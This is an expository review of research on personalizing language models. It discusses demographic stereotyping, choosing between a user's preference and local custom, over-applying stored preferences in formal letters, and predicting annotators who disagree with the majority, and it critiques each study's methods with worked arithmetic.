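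Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over everyone. They also wanted to know whether the models had kept the differences between people or replaced each person with a typical member of their group. For this they calculated a homogenization rate, which works as follows:

1. Find the centre of the person's group, meaning the median answer to each question among people of, say, the same age.
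2. Measure how far the person's own answers are from that centre.
3. Measure how far the model's answers for that person are from it.
4. Count the person as homogenized if the model's answers are closer to the centre.

If a group's median answers to two questions are 6 and 3, someone who answers 9 and 4 is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 away from the centre. If the model predicts 7 and 3 for this person, its prediction is only 1 away from the centre, so the person counts as homogenized. The rate is the percentage of people who are homogenized, averaged over six ways of grouping them.

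| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Homogenized, profile | Homogenized, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 55% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 67% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 80% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 69% | 47% |

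Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, by up to 0.27. But the large gains were limited to the two models that did worst without a profile, and GPT-5.1 gained only 0.03. The best score with a profile, 0.62, is barely higher than the 0.60 that Qwen2.5-7B got by giving the same answers for everybody. A model can reach a fairly high correlation just by predicting high numbers on the questions that nearly everyone answers with a high number, so these scores are weak evidence of whether it can distinguish one person from another.

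Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to check that the models were drawing on each person's group and not just giving bland answers. In the five models that had become more accurate, homogenization was significantly higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones for all six ways of grouping people.

### When resembling the group is a mistake

Zhong and colleagues compare the models with a human baseline of 50%, the rate they get by replacing each person's answers with those of a random member of the same group. They treat higher rates as a sign of stereotyping. But a good predictor shouldn't match this baseline. On a question where the answers within a group have variance σ², predicting the group's mean for everyone gives an average squared error of σ². Predicting the answer of a random member gives 2σ², because the guess varies as much as the person's own answer.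 A model that knows only someone's group would therefore double its average squared error by matching the baseline.

A model that predicted every answer perfectly would have a rate of 0%, one that copied a random member of the group would have a rate of about 50%, and one that always gave the group's typical answers would have a rate close to 100%. A model can also get a low rate by giving erratic answers that are far from everyone's. This probably explains why Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate with a profile, since it also had the lowest accuracy.

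So a rate of 81% from a six-line profile isn't a mistake in itself, because the models had no information about the individual beyond their group. A bigger worry is that, with a profile, five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups, which doesn't make predictions better. The differences were about 46% too large for Qwen2.5-72B and 77% too large for QwQ-32B, although GPT-5.1 made them slightly too small.

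Models can also make members of a group too alike and get wrong which groups favour what. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated people with real survey respondents. Two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of options 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people. In 110 comparisons where one real group supported a position more than another did, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 and in the opposite direction in 51. Stereotypes no more accurate than chance don't help a model predict what even typical members of a group want.

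Zhong and colleagues suggest that developers give models a user's past conversations instead of a demographic profile, because homogenization was lower with conversations for all seven models. But a prediction can be less typical of the group and still be wrong about the person. The five models that profiles had helped were less accurate with conversations than with profiles, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 did worse with conversations than with no information.

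This is not surprising, because GPT-5 wrote the user's side of the conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they contained little real information about the people's values. Zhong and colleagues also tried 80 real conversations from another dataset, and three of four models again moved significantly further from the group's centre. But for these they measured only that distance, not the accuracy of the answers. Their suggestion may well be right, but testing it would require real conversations with people who have also answered the survey.

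In a small additional experiment, GPT-5.1 received each person's profile along with statements based on that person's own survey answers, for instance that they were sceptical of government. Homogenization rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. This may be because the statements matched what is typical of the person's group. But if GPT-5.1 also moved towards the group when a statement was unusual for that group, it was ignoring evidence that should outweigh a stereotype.

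Older evidence suggests that models do have trouble with such combinations. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024), models had to express the views of people described by a group and an opinion, and were 9.7% less likely to follow the description when the opinion was unusual for the group. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) presents a method for preserving unusual combinations, but reports that the model still often turns someone who is socially liberal and supports military spending into a more consistent type.

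### How the model learns about the group

Users rarely begin by listing their age, sex and education. More often, a model sees a name or picks up hints from how they write. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models. Four used a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the user's message or the developer's instructions. The other two used a past conversation, written by either a person or a model.

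The models gave broadly similar answers whichever cue they received, but the differences between groups varied with the cue. An experimenter could find that a model treats men and women differently when the prompt states the user's gender, but not when it gives a name. Explicit statements generally produced the strongest bias. Some questions were about whether the user should see a doctor, and doctors had confirmed that the right answer was the same for everyone, so any consistent difference between groups on those questions is a mistake.

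Zhong and colleagues used very explicit profiles, so their results may show more stereotyping than users would encounter in practice. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that take speech as input. The models could often identify a speaker's age or gender from their voice but mostly failed to adapt their answers when asked to. Stating the age or gender in writing made them much better at adapting but also more prone to stereotyping.

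### The case for using group information

When there is no evidence about an individual, the preferences common in their group can be a better guess than those common in general. A shop assistant helping a stranger find a present for a six-year-old, for example, would do badly to ignore the child's age. Weeber and colleagues cite earlier work in which answers were more helpful when tailored to the user's group. Zhong and colleagues' results also support using profiles with models that have poor defaults, though they suggest that a model with good defaults gains little.

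Ambilduke and colleagues hold that a model should tailor its answer to someone's age or gender only if the person asks for that. This makes stereotyping easy to define in a test, because any other use of the information counts as a mistake. But the rule is stricter than most people are with each other. An adult explaining the tides to a small child uses simple words without being asked, and the child would be worse off otherwise. A more flexible rule would consider how strong the link between the group and the preference really is, and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Simple words do little harm to an unusually advanced six-year-old, who can ask for more. Steering a woman away from a well-paid job because of what women usually choose could harm her a great deal, and she might never find out.

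A system can also group people by taste instead of demographics. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), people judged app designs and disagreed in ways that would have been hard to predict. For example, some liked pictures as a visual aid, while others found them distracting. The researchers hypothesize that when a new user has made only a few judgements, a system can fill the gap with feedback from people who judged similar designs the same way. Someone who rejects two layouts for having too many pictures would then get suggestions based on feedback from others who dislike pictures, whatever their age or job. This should suit people who are unusual for their demographic group, as long as enough other users share their taste.

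## When a person's wish goes against local custom

Someone who dislikes a custom may still have good reason to follow it, because other people may mind if they don't. A model that gives advice therefore has to understand the person's wish and weigh it against the custom. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found that models asked to choose between the two usually choose the custom. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error, in which a model told that a user likes jokes puts them in a letter to the tax office.

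### How the scenarios work

In one of Borah and colleagues' scenarios, someone at a dinner in Korea offers a guest a cigarette. The custom is to accept it and smoke with the group, but the guest would rather decline politely and keep chatting. The model reads about the situation, the custom and the preference. It must then answer either that the guest should follow the custom or that the preference is acceptable, and give a one-sentence reason.

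The customs come from two existing collections. NormAd-ETI supplied 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, and CultureAtlas, which draws on Wikipedia, supplied 4,007 usable descriptions of customs in 149 countries. For each custom, GPT-4o wrote a plausible conflicting preference, such as wanting a separate portion at an Ethiopian meal where people share a dish. Four people checked a sample of 200 scenarios and found 96% clear and plausible. GPT-5.4-mini then screened the full set.

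Each scenario has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, such as a host, whose country determines the custom. Changing the actor's country and both people's ages and genders produced 48 versions of each scenario, or 318,720 in total. Borah and colleagues also varied who wanted to depart from the custom, which changes what it means for a model to side with it:

| Who wants to depart from the custom | What the answer "follow the custom" does |
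|---|---|
| Only the actor | Overrides the actor's wish and satisfies the receiver's |
| Only the receiver | Gives the actor what they want |
| Both | Overrides both people's wishes |

Neither answer counts as correct. The score is simply the percentage of valid answers that allow the preference.

### How often models allowed the preference

The main test covered GPT-5.4-mini and five small open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On average they allowed the preference about 24% of the time, but the models differed enormously. These are their rates in one set of runs:

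| Model | Customs from CultureAtlas | Customs from NormAd-ETI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 13% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The rates in the table average 17%, but Llama reached 78% in other runs, so the rates depend heavily on the prompt and the choice of scenarios. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini consistently allowed a person's preference most often, and Mistral hardly ever did. In the versions of the cigarette scenario that Borah and colleagues inspected, Llama let the guest decline 97% of the time and Mistral never did.

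The importance of a preference made almost no difference to whether models allowed it. They allowed 24.4% of low-stakes preferences, such as using whichever hand is free, and 23.5% of strong ones, such as those about health, diet or privacy. A good adviser would give more weight to a medical diet than to a small convenience. Models may do this more than these figures show, because Borah and colleagues sorted the preferences by keyword, and strong preferences may have come up more often against more important customs. A fairer test would keep the cigarette scenario fixed and change only the guest's reason, from not being in the mood to having asthma.

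The kind of preference mattered somewhat more. Models allowed 29.9% of preferences about taste, style or identity, compared with 18.5% of those about comfort or habit.

Rates also varied by country, from 2.7% to 35.2%. Llama was most permissive about customs in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least permissive about those in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since some customs are stricter than others, but some may come from stereotypes. The actor's and receiver's ages and genders each shifted the average by less than 1.5 percentage points.

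### What people said about the same customs

Borah and colleagues also surveyed 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using 63 of the scenarios. Participants said what they would do in the actor's place and what most people would consider appropriate. They chose the preference over the custom for themselves 23–42% of the time, depending on the country.

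So the models' average of 24% is not obviously too low. But a participant who enjoys sharing a dish would happily follow the Ethiopian custom, and we can't infer from that whether they think someone who dislikes sharing should have to follow it.

People disagreed most about customs in their own country. The more popular answer got about 80% of the votes there, compared with about 90% for nearby countries, so a custom may seem firmer to outsiders than to the people who live with it. In one scenario, a friend at a Brazilian market waves the actor to the front of the queue. At most 20% of the Brazilians who answered would have gone to the front, although 60–80% said most people would find that appropriate. The models had the actor stay in place no more than 20% of the time. Borah and colleagues chose this example because people and models disagreed, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

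### Knowing what someone wants and deferring to it

The cigarette scenario tests whether a model defers to the guest's preference, meaning that it accepts the preference as a good enough reason to act. It doesn't test whether the model can infer the preference, because the prompt states it. Mistral may have understood that the guest didn't want to smoke and still answered that they should. Similarly, the three-year-olds who correctly reported a puppet's wish to tear up a painting didn't necessarily approve of it. A model could also allow every preference without understanding any of them.

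Two changes would turn this into a test of inference. The scenario could give clues to the guest's preference instead of stating it, for instance that the guest went outside the last two times people lit up. The model would then answer separate questions about what the guest wants to do and what the guest should do. If it answers that the guest wants to smoke, it has failed to infer the preference. Answering that the guest wants to decline but should smoke would show that it inferred the preference but did not defer to it.

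Whether anyone would mind does seem to affect models' answers. Borah and colleagues ran a smaller check on larger versions of the five open-weight models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters. These allowed the preference 1.9% of the time when only the actor wanted to depart from the custom, and 26.2% of the time when the receiver wanted to as well. The second figure is more worrying. Overruling the actor in the first case may reflect the receiver's wishes, but the models still told the actor to follow the custom about three quarters of the time when both people wanted to ignore it.

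### When siding with custom is right

The case for following a custom is strongest when breaking it would hurt someone else. In another scenario, a visitor from Niger at a restaurant in the United States would rather round up the bill than leave the customary tip of 15–20%. If a model approves, the waiter loses money. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) calls someone in the waiter's position a "non-user", a person who doesn't operate the assistant but is affected by what it does. By contrast, the guest who declines a cigarette causes the host little more than a moment's awkwardness, while accepting it could harm the guest's health.

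Sometimes the person who breaks the custom is the one who would suffer for it. In one scenario, an American woman in Afghanistan would rather wear a loose scarf around her neck than cover her hair before going outside. A good adviser would warn her of the risks, and she might then no longer want to go out uncovered. In many other cases, the best advice is a compromise, such as asking the Ethiopian host for a separate plate. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that their two answer options don't allow for compromise.

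Models may also be less attached to custom when someone asks for advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas from users in ten countries. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local answers to the World Values Survey, and on arranged marriage it was about 1.8 points more individualist. It was clearly more deferential than the survey answers only on whether to challenge a manager.

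This makes it doubtful that the preference for custom in Borah and colleagues' test carries over to ordinary conversation with stronger models. But a country's average is a poor standard for judging personal advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about an arranged marriage may be asking because they don't share the usual view. Jeripity Venkata also had to use survey answers to a different question, about divorce, as the standard for arranged marriage.

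### Jokes in a letter to the tax office

Yoon and colleagues tested whether models ignore a user's preference where it would be inappropriate. They invented ten users and gave the model about 152 facts on each. Five of each user's facts were preferences for how the assistant should respond: its role, format, tone, use of things like emojis or bold type, and what to call the user. For each user, the model wrote 39 formal messages to recipients such as banks, doctors and landlords. In a letter to the tax office about a discrepancy, for example, bold type is acceptable but a humorous tone isn't.

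Three of the researchers independently decided which preferences suited which messages, and kept only the cases on which they all agreed. This left 1,950 combinations of user, message and preference. DeepSeek-R1 judged whether each preference showed up in the message, and it agreed with a person on 89% of a sample. Yoon and colleagues then calculated how often each model used suitable and unsuitable preferences. They also tried adding an instruction to leave out any preference that would violate the norms of the task:

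| Model | Suitable preferences used | Unsuitable preferences used | Unsuitable, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 38% | Not reported |

One message to a tenant screening company described the user's rental history as "about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention", which could keep the user from getting a flat. Someone who likes a chatbot to joke with them probably doesn't want it to joke with their future landlord, so the model's error was to apply the preference more widely than the user meant, rather than to defer too much to what the user wants.

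All ten models that Yoon and colleagues tested could list every preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the errors. The standard prompt partly explains them, because it told the models that the stored facts "should be considered" in constructing a response. The added instruction removed most of the errors for Gemini and Claude, and use of suitable preferences fell by less than four percentage points in all four models that received it. But GPT-5.2 still used about a fifth of the unsuitable preferences and DeepSeek about two fifths, so a better prompt doesn't fully solve the problem.

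Models can often tell that a preference is unsuitable but still use it. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked Gemma-4-31B only to decide which of Yoon and colleagues' preferences suited each message, and it rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones. But when Gemma wrote the messages, a judge model scored Gemma's use of unsuitable preferences at 9.44 out of 10. The score fell to 1.06 when Gemma made its decisions in a separate step and then received them in the writing prompt. Separating the steps also greatly reduced the problem in three other models.

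### Newer models and real users

The problem persists in newer models. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on pairs of situations with the same request and the same stored preference. The preference suited only one situation in each pair, but the models applied it to both in 71–92% of pairs. They handled both situations correctly in only 4–18% of pairs.

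Some of these failures are debatable. In one, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later. This counted as a failure, but such a user might well agree with the advice.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one of which drew on stored facts about them. They preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time and the other 41.9%. When the prompt pushed the model to use personal facts wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers selected questions on which the two answers differed most, so these percentages don't describe everyday use, but they suggest that users dislike heavy-handed personalization.

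### How one model can make both errors

Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 was evaluated on both Borah and colleagues' test and Yoon and colleagues'. It allowed fewer than 1% of preferences that went against a custom, but put 38% of unsuitable preferences into formal messages. So it doesn't consistently favour either custom or users' preferences.

The prompts may explain part of this. Borah and colleagues stated the custom, whereas Yoon and colleagues stated the preferences and left the model to infer that a tax office expects a formal letter. A model that gives too much weight to what the prompt states could make both errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the cigarette scenario states the guest's preference as well as the custom. Researchers could test this explanation by leaving the custom out of that scenario and telling the model that the tax letter should be formal.

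A model could also do well on either test by following a fixed rule that would fail on the other. If it always followed custom, it would keep jokes out of the tax letter but tell the guest to smoke. A model that always followed the stated preference would let the guest refuse, but it would also put jokes in the letter. A better test would mix both kinds of case and score each kind separately. For a user who dislikes smoking and loves emojis, for example, the model would have to let them refuse the cigarette but leave emojis out of their letter to the tax office.

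## Predicting a person who disagrees with the majority

In the tests about cigarettes and tax letters, the prompt stated what the person wanted, but often a model has only a record of someone's earlier choices. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed models some of one person's past judgements of chatbot replies and had them predict that person's judgements of new ones. Several people judged each reply, so the researchers could also check the predictions in cases where someone disagreed with the others.

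### How the predictions work

He and colleagues took 1,400 conversations from a public dataset made by Anthropic, each ending with two possible replies from a chatbot. Professional data labelers chose the more helpful reply for half of the conversations and the more harmless one for the other half, or answered "neutral". Ten of the 32 labelers did both tasks, so each task had 21 people. Each person judged 100 conversations per task, and three people judged each conversation.

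The annotators then watched a replay of their own clicks and mouse movements and explained their decisions aloud. This took about five minutes per conversation, compared with one minute for the judgement itself.

The researchers set aside 60 of each person's 100 judgements for testing and drew examples from the other 40. They gave each model one, two, four or eight examples, with or without the person's explanations and a log of their clicks. The model predicted first whether the person would have a preference and then, if so, which reply they would prefer. The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier. All date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

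### Why overall accuracy is misleading

Suppose Anna answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a reply is acceptable, and disagrees with the majority on 20 of them. Someone who always predicts the majority's answer will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about her. A model that correctly predicts 10 of her 20 disagreements, but wrongly predicts disagreement on 8 of the other 80 questions, will be right 82% of the time. The two scores are nearly the same, even though only the model correctly predicts any of Anna's disagreements.

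He and colleagues therefore use a measure called alignment lift. It is the rate at which the model departs from the majority when the person does, minus the rate at which it departs when the person doesn't. In this example, the lift is 10/20 − 8/80 = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A model whose departures are unrelated to Anna's has a lift of zero.

A high lift doesn't guarantee high accuracy, as a bolder model shows:

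| Prediction | Anna's departures caught, out of 20 | Wrong departures, out of 80 | Alignment lift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority's answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Cautious model | 10 | 8 | 0.4 | 82% |
| Bold model | 14 | 24 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Coin toss | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50% |

To see when departing pays, let *d* be the share of questions on which Anna departs from the majority. Let *h* be the model's hit rate, meaning how often it departs when she does, and *f* its false-alarm rate, meaning how often it departs when she doesn't. Then

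accuracy = *d* × *h* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *f*).

Always predicting the majority's answer gives an accuracy of 1 − *d*, so the model does better only if *d* × *h* is greater than (1 − *d*) × *f*, or

*h* / *f* > (1 − *d*) / *d*.

If Anna departs from the majority 20% of the time, the hit rate must be more than four times the false-alarm rate. The cautious model's hit rate is five times its false-alarm rate, but the bold model's is only 2.3 times. If she departed 10% of the time, the hit rate would have to be more than nine times the false-alarm rate.

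This is the same arithmetic as in the broccoli example, where a clue made broccoli the better guess only if a broccoli lover was more than 13 times as likely as someone else to give it.

### How accurate the predictions were

The table compares ways of predicting each person's judgement, using conversations where at least two of the three annotators agreed. The models' figures are averages over all 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of example.

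| Way of predicting | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The label that most of the three annotators chose | 80% | 77% |
| Models with the person's own examples | 49% | 53% |
| The person's own most common label | 50% | 46% |
| The most common label overall | 45% | 34% |

The models did about as well as a rule that always predicts the label the person uses most. Their advantage on helpfulness could be due to chance. He et al. conclude that their method should complement such simple rules rather than replace them.

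The best combinations did better than these averages. With eight examples and the person's explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 58% of the time on harmlessness and 56% on helpfulness, which was 10 and 6 percentage points better than without examples. But picking the best of 64 combinations after seeing the results favours those that scored well by chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only three combinations were reliably better than the same model without examples on harmlessness, and none were on helpfulness. Explanations helped fairly consistently, but adding the log of clicks to the judgements lowered accuracy.

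When predicting whether someone would have a preference, a model saw equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples, which made it hard to learn how often that person really answered "neutral". The annotators chose "neutral" 44% of the time on harmlessness, while the models predicted it 10–20% of the time with examples and about 2% or less without them. A developer could tell the model how often the person uses each label.

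The 80% and 77% in the top row are also too generous to the majority, because the majority includes the person whose judgement is being predicted. If the other two annotators disagree with each other, that person's own vote decides the majority. A fairer comparison is to copy the label of one other annotator. About 61% of the harmlessness conversations must have had a lone dissenter, since lone dissents made up 20.2% of judgements and each such conversation has three judgements. Copying a colleague is always right when all three agree and right a third of the time when one dissents, which gives

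0.39 + 0.61 / 3 ≈ 0.60.

The same calculation gives about 53% for helpfulness, which is what the models achieved on average. The models had no access to colleagues' answers, and neither would a chatbot that has just written a new reply.

### Accuracy on people's disagreements

A deviation item is one on which the person's judgement differs from the majority's. He and colleagues report the models' alignment lift and their accuracy on these items. When the models departed from the majority on deviation items, they matched the person's exact label 61.7% of the time on harmlessness and 63.2% on helpfulness. Dividing accuracy by these percentages gives the hit rate, which is the share of deviation items on which the models departed from the majority. For harmlessness, accuracy was 36.7%, so the hit rate is 36.7 / 61.7 ≈ 59.5%, and subtracting the lift gives the false-alarm rate.

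| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that departed from the majority | 20.2% | 23.3% |
| Exact label right on deviation items | 36.7% | 36.0% |
| Hit rate | 59.5% | 57.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 47.8% | 42.3% |
| Alignment lift | 0.117 | 0.147 |

The models departed from the majority only slightly more often when the person did. On harmlessness, the hit rate was 1.2 times the false-alarm rate. It would have to be about four times the false-alarm rate for a model to predict the person's label more accurately than the majority's label does, and higher still because, with three labels, a model can correctly predict a departure and still pick the wrong label. With this many false alarms, a model couldn't beat the majority's label even if it caught every departure and chose the right label each time.

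The models' accuracy on deviation items was only about three points above the 33% expected from picking one of the three labels at random, so it is less impressive than a comparison with majority prediction suggests. He and colleagues point out that predicting the majority's label would score zero on these items by definition, and that the models must therefore be using something else.

Even the positive lift doesn't show that the models learned about individuals. When the better reply is hard to pick, annotators are more likely to disagree, and a model is more likely to differ from the majority no matter whom it is trying to predict. Suppose a model with no information about the individual differs from the majority on 60% of conversations with a lone dissenter and 36% of unanimous ones. Its hit rate is 60%, because every deviation item comes from a conversation with a dissenter. Its false-alarm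 rate is about 48%, because about half of the judgements that agree with the majority come from unanimous conversations. Its lift, the difference between the two rates, would be 0.12, the same as the real models' lift on harmlessness.

A comparison that keeps the conversation the same gives better evidence of personalization. He and colleagues tested how well the models predicted each person's judgements when given another annotator's examples instead of the person's own. On harmlessness, the models were right 47.7% of the time with the person's own examples and 45.0% with someone else's. On helpfulness, the figures were 51.5% and 47.1%. Both differences are statistically significant, so the examples carried some information about the individual. On harmlessness, the advantage of the person's own examples grew from nothing with one example to four points with eight, as we'd expect if the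 models were gradually learning about the person. On helpfulness, it was already four points with one example and hardly grew.

However, this comparison covers all judgements, not just disagreements. A more direct test would compare predictions for the dissenter with those for the other two people in conversations where one person disagreed. If the model has learned what is unusual about the dissenter, its predictions should differ from the majority's judgement more often for the dissenter than for the other two.

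The "majority" was also only two people. Suppose 60% of all annotators would prefer reply A and 40% reply B. If three of them compare the replies and one disagrees with the other two, there is a 40% chance that the dissenter chose A, the more popular reply. Many deviation items may therefore involve ordinary preferences, and a better test would ask more people about each conversation.

### How much disagreement is noise

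People sometimes disagree with the majority because they misread, lose concentration or choose almost at random between two similar replies, not because they want something different. A model can't predict these disagreements from someone's earlier choices, and it shouldn't try to cater to them.

In He and colleagues' experiment, annotators who disagreed more often with the others were harder to predict. He and colleagues attribute this to individual styles of judging rather than noise, but careless annotators would also disagree more and be harder to predict. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions again, which He and colleagues acknowledge they didn't do.

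*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small check of how consistent people's preferences are. Ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had called one answer much better the first time, and 59% when they had called one slightly better.

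A simple model shows what 68% could mean. Suppose each person has a stable preference between two answers but picks the wrong one with probability *e*. They will choose the same answer twice if they are right both times or wrong both times, so

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*².

When *e* is 0.2, people repeat their answers 68% of the time, but a model that knew everyone's stable preferences would be right 80% of the time. So this repeat rate isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy, although it does show that 100% is out of reach.

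Errors at this rate could produce a lot of apparent disagreement. If all three people in a group preferred the same answer but each chose wrongly 20% of the time, 16% of judgements would be lone dissents, not far below the 20% and 23% that He and colleagues found. Their annotators were trained professionals who had a third option, so their error rate may have been quite different. But without repeat judgements, we can't rule out that much of their disagreement was noise.

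Repeat judgements would also help to estimate how much of Anna's disagreement is real. Suppose a fraction *g* of her 20 departures reflects stable preferences, and she makes errors 20% of the time. She will repeat 80% of the real departures and 20% of the accidental ones, so the share she repeats is

0.8*g* + 0.2(1 − *g*) = 0.2 + 0.6*g*.

If she disagrees with the majority again on ten of the 20 questions, *g* is 0.5, and about half her original disagreements were real. If she does so on 14, *g* is about 0.83. She would also need to re-answer some questions on which she agreed with the majority, to check her error rate. She would have to wait long enough to forget her first answers. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which tests how well robots can anticipate what individuals want them to do, uses this approach. Each participant judges 20 scenarios twice, and more consistent participants count for more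 in the results.

Other evidence suggests that disagreement is partly noise and partly real differences between people. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people's ratings of images correlated at 0.79 with their own earlier ratings and about 0.67 with other people's. If disagreement were only noise, the two figures should be about the same. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five people labelled political tweets. When the other four all agreed, the most conformist person disagreed with them 1.4% of the time and the least conformist 16.5%. Each person's tendency to disagree was stable, but a stable tendency could come from carelessness as well as from unusual judgment.

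Removing a few bad annotators probably wouldn't solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much people's ratings varied within a theme and found no clear divide between reliable and unreliable people. Most were more consistent than random answers would be, but to varying degrees. Watching how people decide may be an easier way to spot unreliable ratings. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between two answers at least twice, possibly out of indecision, disagreed with each other more often. He and colleagues' click logs might therefore be more useful as simple summaries, such as how often someone returned to a reply.

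### A larger test with repeat answers

Models can do much better than the majority guess when they know more about a person and the person disagrees with the majority more often. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered a long survey, and answered it again two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family:

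| Way of predicting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with the person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details hardly helped, as in the experiments on stereotypes described earlier. With the interview and survey, Claude closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people agreed with themselves. Its predictions matched the person's answers 73% of the time and matched what it would predict with no information about them 64% of the time. With only demographic details, those figures were 61% and 75%.

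This is good evidence that a strong model can pick up on what makes someone's answer differ from the typical one. But the break-even rule is much easier to satisfy here, because participants gave something other than the most common answer about 41% of the time. The hit rate only has to be about 1.5 times the false-alarm rate, provided the model also picks the right alternative. The results were worse in games played for real money, where Claude predicted people's behaviour no better than assuming that everyone would do the average thing, whether it had demographic details or the interview and survey.

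### Do people rank chatbots differently?

People who prefer different replies may also disagree about which models are best. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied this using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two models. They picked the 115 users in a 2023 dataset who had compared models at least 25 times, and ranked up to 20 models separately for each user.

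They did this with Elo ratings and with the Bradley–Terry method. Elo ratings, which come from chess, rise after each win and fall after each loss, and they rise more when the beaten opponent is highly rated. The Bradley–Terry method fits all of a user's votes at once to estimate each model's utility for that user. It uses the same rule that Lucas and colleagues used to link toddlers' preferences to their choices.

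The individual rankings differed greatly from the overall ranking, with an average correlation of 0.43 under Elo and only 0.04 under Bradley–Terry. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for many users.

These numbers probably exaggerate how much tastes differ. An average user made about 60 comparisons among 20 models, so each model took part in only about six. Even if everyone had the same tastes, a model that people prefer 60% of the time would have a 46% chance of winning three or fewer of its six comparisons, so a user's ranking would often differ from the overall one by chance. The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 is also suspicious, because both figures come from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but with so few votes it may just be more sensitive to noise.

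A simulation could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could create 115 artificial users who all share the overall ranking, give them the same comparisons as the real users, and add realistic randomness to their votes. If the artificial users' individual rankings also correlated with the overall ranking at about 0.04, the low correlation among real users would not be evidence that their tastes differ.

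Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's ratings of the models from the topics they asked about and how they wrote. Neural networks trained on 97 users made predictions for the other 18. Their typical error was 0.450 for both Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings, in standardized units, compared with 0.688 and 0.510 when every user was given the average ratings. This suggests that some differences between users are real, since a user's writing style couldn't help predict pure noise. But the evidence is weak because the researchers used the same 18 users to choose the networks' designs and to test them.

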